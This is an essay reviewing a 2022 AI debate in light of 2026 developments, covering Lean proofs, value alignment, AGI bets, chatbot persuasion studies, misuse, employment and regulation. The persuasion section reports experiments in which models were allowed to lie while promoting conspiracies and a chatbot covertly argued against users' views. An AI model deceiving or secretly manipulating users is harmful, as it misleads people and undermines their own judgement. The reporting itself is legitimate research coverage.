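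Proof checkers are better evidence for his view. Lean is a language in which people or machines can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and has no version for human readers. It also relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years. Without these symbolic tools, nobody would have had reason to believe the proof.

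OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% came with code for the proof checker Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The rest were proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, three of which have already been retracted because of a sign error. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had not explained how it used Lean. The model might have checked its work against Lean many times before writing the prose, or practised on Lean during training. He concluded that the results could be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean, with no value outside mathematics.

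Another way to settle the question is to ask who makes the symbols. In Ferrucci's design, people decide where the network stops and the reasoner starts. A model that writes Lean or Python produces the symbols itself and has learned in training when they help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The model wrote compact symbolic notes on how each environment worked, and outperformed people on 96% of the levels. Marcus, who had campaigned for such models of the world for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Clune could feel vindicated too, since as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody programmed the notes in. Marcus was right that networks would need symbols, but the most impressive systems seem to have learned to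 use them, which is closer to what Clune expected than to Ferrucci's design.

### Should people write the values down?

In a second talk, Clune argued against programming machines with explicit values. He expected learned systems to far outperform anything hand-coded, and society to adopt the most powerful AI available, whatever its values. He also thought nobody knows how to program ethics. Isaac Asimov's stories about robots with three built-in laws are largely about how such laws go wrong. Clune preferred reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a system's responses and training makes the kind of responses they approve of more likely. The feedback would have to be a never-ending stream of examples, debates and difficult cases.

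His first reason is a prediction about competition, and governments could make it false by banning powerful systems whose values nobody has checked. His second reason is stronger, but Rossi had an answer to it. She said a machine can't get values from data alone, but also needs rules and a hybrid design that can represent them. She argued that even if nobody can hard-code every value, people must at some point be able to see from outside what the values are. A system that has only learned its values stores them in billions of numbers, where no citizen or court can read them. Ferrucci agreed that people have to design the values and settle on them in advance, because explaining a horrible decision afterwards doesn't make it acceptable.

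Choi asked whose values the machine would learn. She presented Delphi, a research prototype that adds a model of everyday moral judgement to a language model and can recognise that a suggestion might be dangerous. She said reinforcement learning could bring such a system into line with social norms, but only if it had some prior knowledge to build on. She also wanted AI to respect different cultures and to know when people disagree, as people generally do. Simple feedback makes this difficult. If six people in ten approve of an answer and training rewards the majority view, the model learns to give everyone that answer, regardless of what the other four think.

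OpenAI's current method combines elements of both sides. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, was reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It dropped much of its detailed guidance on style and is exploring training that teaches models why the principles matter.

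The written principles partly support Rossi's position, since anyone can read and criticise them. But they are not rules in her sense, because no separate module enforces them. A network has to learn them from training, as Clune wanted, and reading the document doesn't show how well it has learned them. Teaching the reasons is a sensible response to Clune's worry about difficult cases, since a model trained on the reasons for a rule is more likely to handle cases the rule doesn't quite fit. Choi's question is still open, because the Spec includes human agency among its values but a single company sets the firm boundaries for users in every culture.

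### Thirty per cent by 2030

Clune ended his talk on architecture by forecasting a 30% chance of AGI by 2030. He defined AGI as AI "capable of doing more than 50% of economically valuable human work". He thought the current approach would be enough, with some important improvements, and that society was not ready. Marcus replied, "I'll take your bet."

To see what he was accepting, imagine a pot of 100 dollars. At Clune's odds, Clune puts in 30 and Marcus 70, and the winner takes everything. If AGI arrives, Clune gains 70, and if it doesn't, Marcus gains 30. Someone who takes Marcus's side and thinks the chance of AGI is p expects to gain

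30 × (1 − p) − 70 × p = 30 − 100p

dollars. At a chance of 5% that is 25 dollars. At 30% it is nothing, which is what makes the odds fair by Clune's estimate. So Marcus's reply tells us only that he put the chance below 30%. At even odds, Clune too should have wanted Marcus's side.

There is no sign that they ever agreed terms. The accounts of the debate mention no stakes, judges or exact deadline, and "by 2030" could mean the start of that year or the end. Marcus did not mention the bet in his post, although he was keen on such bets. In June, Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) had publicly pressed Elon Musk to accept one on AGI.

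Two years later, in December 2024, Marcus made a proper bet with Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks, a panel of judges and a deadline at the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. If AI can do eight of them, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds Brundage had to be about 91% sure of winning to expect a gain. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the ten. One of them, turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check, looks much closer to being achieved after that autumn's results.

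*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) gives two reasons why Marcus still does not think AGI has arrived. The first is that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the model for months, which AGI would not have needed. The second is that the work depended on Lean and mathlib, and medicine and business have nothing like them. The first reason is already weakening, because most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarises. The second is more convincing, because diagnosis and business planning are open-ended rather than verifiable tasks.

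The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), giving about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040.

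Both men set a higher bar than Clune, whose threshold is half of valuable work, so AI could pass his threshold much earlier even if Erdil's 2040 is right. The main difficulty for Clune's forecast is physical work. His definition does not exclude building, nursing or cooking, and an AI that matched every expert at desk work might still fall short of half of what people are paid to do. Even so, his 30% estimate, which looked daring in 2022, now looks moderate.

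## Misinformation, misuse, work and government

Several speakers feared harms that do not depend on whether or when AGI arrives. Kai-Fu Lee wondered whether AI-generated content would do society more good than harm, and he particularly feared targeted persuasion. A company that knows what each user clicks on could write each one a different advertisement, and a hostile group could do the same with propaganda. Marcus also feared misinformation but worried more about its quantity than its targeting.

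### Cheap, plentiful and unreliable

Earlier that month, Marcus had argued in *AI's Jurassic Park moment* that three facts together made language models dangerous. First, their output is often made up. When asked why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk, for example, a model might generate the claim that it helps to balance the nutrients. Second, people can automate the models to produce misinformation in any quantity. Third, the models cost almost nothing to run, so the price of disinformation would fall towards zero.

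Marcus thought the unreliability of language models was an advantage for propagandists. He pointed to a 2016 report by Rand, an American research organisation, on the "firehose" style of Russian propaganda, which relies on volume and tries to leave people unsure what they can trust. Propagandists with that aim don't need their stories to agree with each other.

To show how much cheaper misinformation had become, Marcus wrote that Russian troll farms, where people are paid to post under false names, had spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 American election, while a custom language model now cost less than $500,000. The model would pay for itself in about two weeks only if it replaced the whole operation. It replaces just the writers, and people still have to set up accounts that look real, stop the platforms from closing them and attract readers.

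He proposed four remedies:

- Social media companies and search engines should ban misleading machine-written content and remove users who regularly post it.
- Governments should consider treating misinformation like libel when someone produces it with enough malice and in enough volume.
- Platforms should have to check that accounts belong to people, using methods that keep those people anonymous.
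- Researchers should build a new kind of AI to fight misinformation, by joining language models to databases and reasoning systems.

The libel proposal is the most drastic. A court can decide whether a statement damaged one person's reputation, but a false claim about a vaccine has no single victim who could sue. A government would probably have to bring the case, which would give it great power over what counts as false.

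### Wrong answers about voting

Accidental error is the easiest part of Marcus's argument to test. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the seven-chatbot test mentioned earlier, which Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned before the US midterm elections. The researchers asked the chatbots common questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In October, 5.9% of the answers about how to vote could have misled a voter, for instance by making them miss a deadline.

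Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for developers, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website. When voting questions were asked in Spanish, 32% produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) had reported in September on a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That is well above the 14% in the October test, but an incomplete answer is less serious than a wrong one.

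Errors at this rate could prevent some people from voting, but they are far from the "tidal wave of misinformation" that Marcus predicted. The bigger problem may be that people don't notice them. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for checking the answers helped make people more sceptical.

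### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured each effect against that group.

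The human persuaders competed for cash prizes. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues. Some later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
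| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made only about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. This supports Marcus's view that unreliability is not an obstacle for propagandists.

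In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that 36% to 42% of AI's effect remained after one month.

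AI can also promote false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, though a later correction reversed the increase. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

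Marcus was therefore too pessimistic when he wrote that language models were poor at fighting misinformation. But instructions and refusals restrain only people who use a model with its developer's safeguards in place. A group with its own copy can try to remove those safeguards, and it no longer needs $500,000 to get one, because several companies let anyone download powerful models.

Evidence for Lee's fear of targeting is weaker. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts two results. In a 2024 study, messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but in 2025 work by Hackenburg's group, personalisation had only small effects. Knowledge of its users may therefore help an advertiser less than Lee supposed. However, the 2025 work was about politics, and an advertisement can succeed by showing people something they already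 want, without changing their minds.

All these experiments share the weakness that their participants had agreed to listen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary use, with 3,160 people. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

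Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. That seems right for most uses of AI. But a company with hundreds of millions of users could shift opinion by one point among all of them at once, and some elections are decided by smaller margins.

### Elections since 2024

If cheap misinformation were swaying many voters, recent elections should show some sign of it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) from the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan thought people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

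In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects of AI persuasion in the US midterms of November 2026. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost heavily. A few campaigns also used chatbots to canvass by text message. In one of them, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or roughly two or three of every thousand targeted. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five foreign operations, none of which had gained a real audience. Tadepalli notes that many such groups had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

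The Republican defeat proves little, since the party might have lost by more without the advertisements. OpenAI can also report only the operations it has caught. The reply rate is more informative because it suggests that the obstacle is getting voters to pay attention.

Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, argued with two colleagues in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that people who want misinformation can already find more than they could read, so adding to the supply changes little, and that most other people don't look for it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) now accepts that AI persuades well, but thinks that getting people's attention and changing views they already hold are harder than being persuasive.

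The cost of campaigning supports the same conclusion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading language models outperform standard campaign advertisements. But in another paper, which Simon cites, Chen and colleagues estimated that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. Although the writing has become almost free, as Marcus predicted, persuading a voter is only a quarter to a half cheaper.

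On this evidence, Marcus was right that the supply of misinformation would grow and wrong, so far, about how much that growth would matter in elections. But the evidence does not settle whether he was right to fear a world in which people no longer know what to trust, because that could happen without anyone changing their vote.

### Misuse and the first death

In his talk on ethics, Clune worried about what bad actors might do with AGI, and Marcus quotes him as calling this one of "the most important questions facing humanity". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that criminal groups and attackers linked to governments were already using AI in cyberattacks. More than 100 experts wrote the report, and Yoshua Bengio, Marcus's opponent in the first debate, chaired it. The experts could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. They also noted that several developers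 had added safeguards to new models after tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

Such safeguards may delay misuse for only a limited time. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models trail the best closed ones at hacking by six to seven months. If the gap stays that small, a company that restricts a dangerous ability gives defenders about half a year to prepare.

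At the end of December 2022, Marcus predicted more specifically in WIRED that 2023 would bring the first death publicly tied to a chatbot. He expected the cause to be hard to prove. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had taken his own life after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot about his fears for the climate. His widow said that without the chatbot he would still be alive. The man had been very anxious before the conversations began, so nobody can be sure that she is right. Marcus's prediction still came true as worded, because it required only a public link.

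Courts may now have to decide what counts as causing harm. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson's worry about incentives comes from his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks imitating people is a bad goal for an economy. A machine that imitates workers can replace them, and they lose bargaining power to its owner. If the machine instead helps workers do things they could not do before, employers still need them, and they can insist on a share of the gains.

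Brynjolfsson illustrates the difference by imagining that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and tunics without working, but still no vaccines or aeroplanes, because most progress since then has come from doing new things. He argues that engineers, executives and governments all favour imitation more than they should. American law, for example, taxes wages more heavily than income from capital, which rewards companies for buying machines instead of hiring people.

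His later research gives the theory some support. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI tends to automate tasks, while employment held up better in jobs where it mostly assists people. AI may not explain the whole decline, because interest rates rose and technology companies cut back on hiring over the same period. The researchers did try to allow for shocks to individual firms.

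AI's effect on employment is still small across the whole economy. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than a million people a month. The count is unreliable because some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway and others don't disclose the cuts that AI did cause. It also misses jobs that employers never advertise, which matter most to young people looking for their first job.

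Call centres look more like an example of the trap. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half the workers who moved on went to other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Marcus has not been alarmist about work. Fortune's *Gary Marcus*, a list of his articles for the magazine, includes one from April 2026 called "9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)".

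### What governments did

Michelle Rempel Garner doubted that politicians were prepared for AI or could put party differences aside to deal with it. The failure of an AI bill in Canada, her own country, later supported her doubt. The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, six months before the debate. The bill was still in committee in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and Parliament's session ended. It died with the session, without a final vote.

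Angela Sheffield asked how to regulate AI that is not general. Legislators have since taken two main approaches. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates uses, so it sets stricter rules for software that screens job applicants than for spam filters. It also has rules for general-purpose models. Several American states have concentrated on the largest developers. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives them only 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

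Neither approach has to decide what counts as AGI, which sensibly avoids Sheffield's problem. But a law about uses may not cover a dangerous ability that nobody has yet put to a listed use, and a law about large developers may not cover a small group with a downloaded model.

The US federal government has relied on a voluntary framework, created by executive order in June 2026, to see top models before release. It has also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, which led Lawfare to describe the arrangement as de facto licensing. Marcus thinks this is inadequate. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his warning that the White House's reliance on self-policing leaves infrastructure vulnerable and that people will die as a result. In May he and two co-authors had complained in Fortune that the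 country had 1,200 AI bills "and no good test for any of them".

Anja Kaspersen was concerned about who holds power in AI and whether they would entrench paths that had already proved dangerous. Marcus made a similar complaint in September in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), writing that the government was "too tight with industry" to have a serious plan. A month later, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before lawmakers, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after the criticism, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Companies in every industry lobby, but Kaspersen's concern is more serious in AI because few legislators can check a company's technical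 claims for themselves.

### Marcus's verdict in 2026

On 24 October 2026, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus returned to a question he had first debated in public in March 2023. The harms he listed were nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, governments' subtle influence on language models, damage to artists and writers, and the wave of hacks that some people were calling "Black October". He accepted that the effects on jobs had been "more modest than some people expected" and that some of his friends had gained a lot from AI, mainly in coding. He concluded that it is "not hard to make the argument" that generative AI has been a net detriment to society.

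Marcus words this cautiously, and he doesn't really weigh the harms against the benefits. He puts no figures on the harms. For the benefits, he relies largely on the economist Torsten Slok, who argues that many of the expected gains have not appeared, and he leaves out that autumn's work in mathematics. Disinformation dominated his warnings in December 2022 but is now one item in a long list, and the evidence that it has done great harm is weaker than the evidence about hacking.
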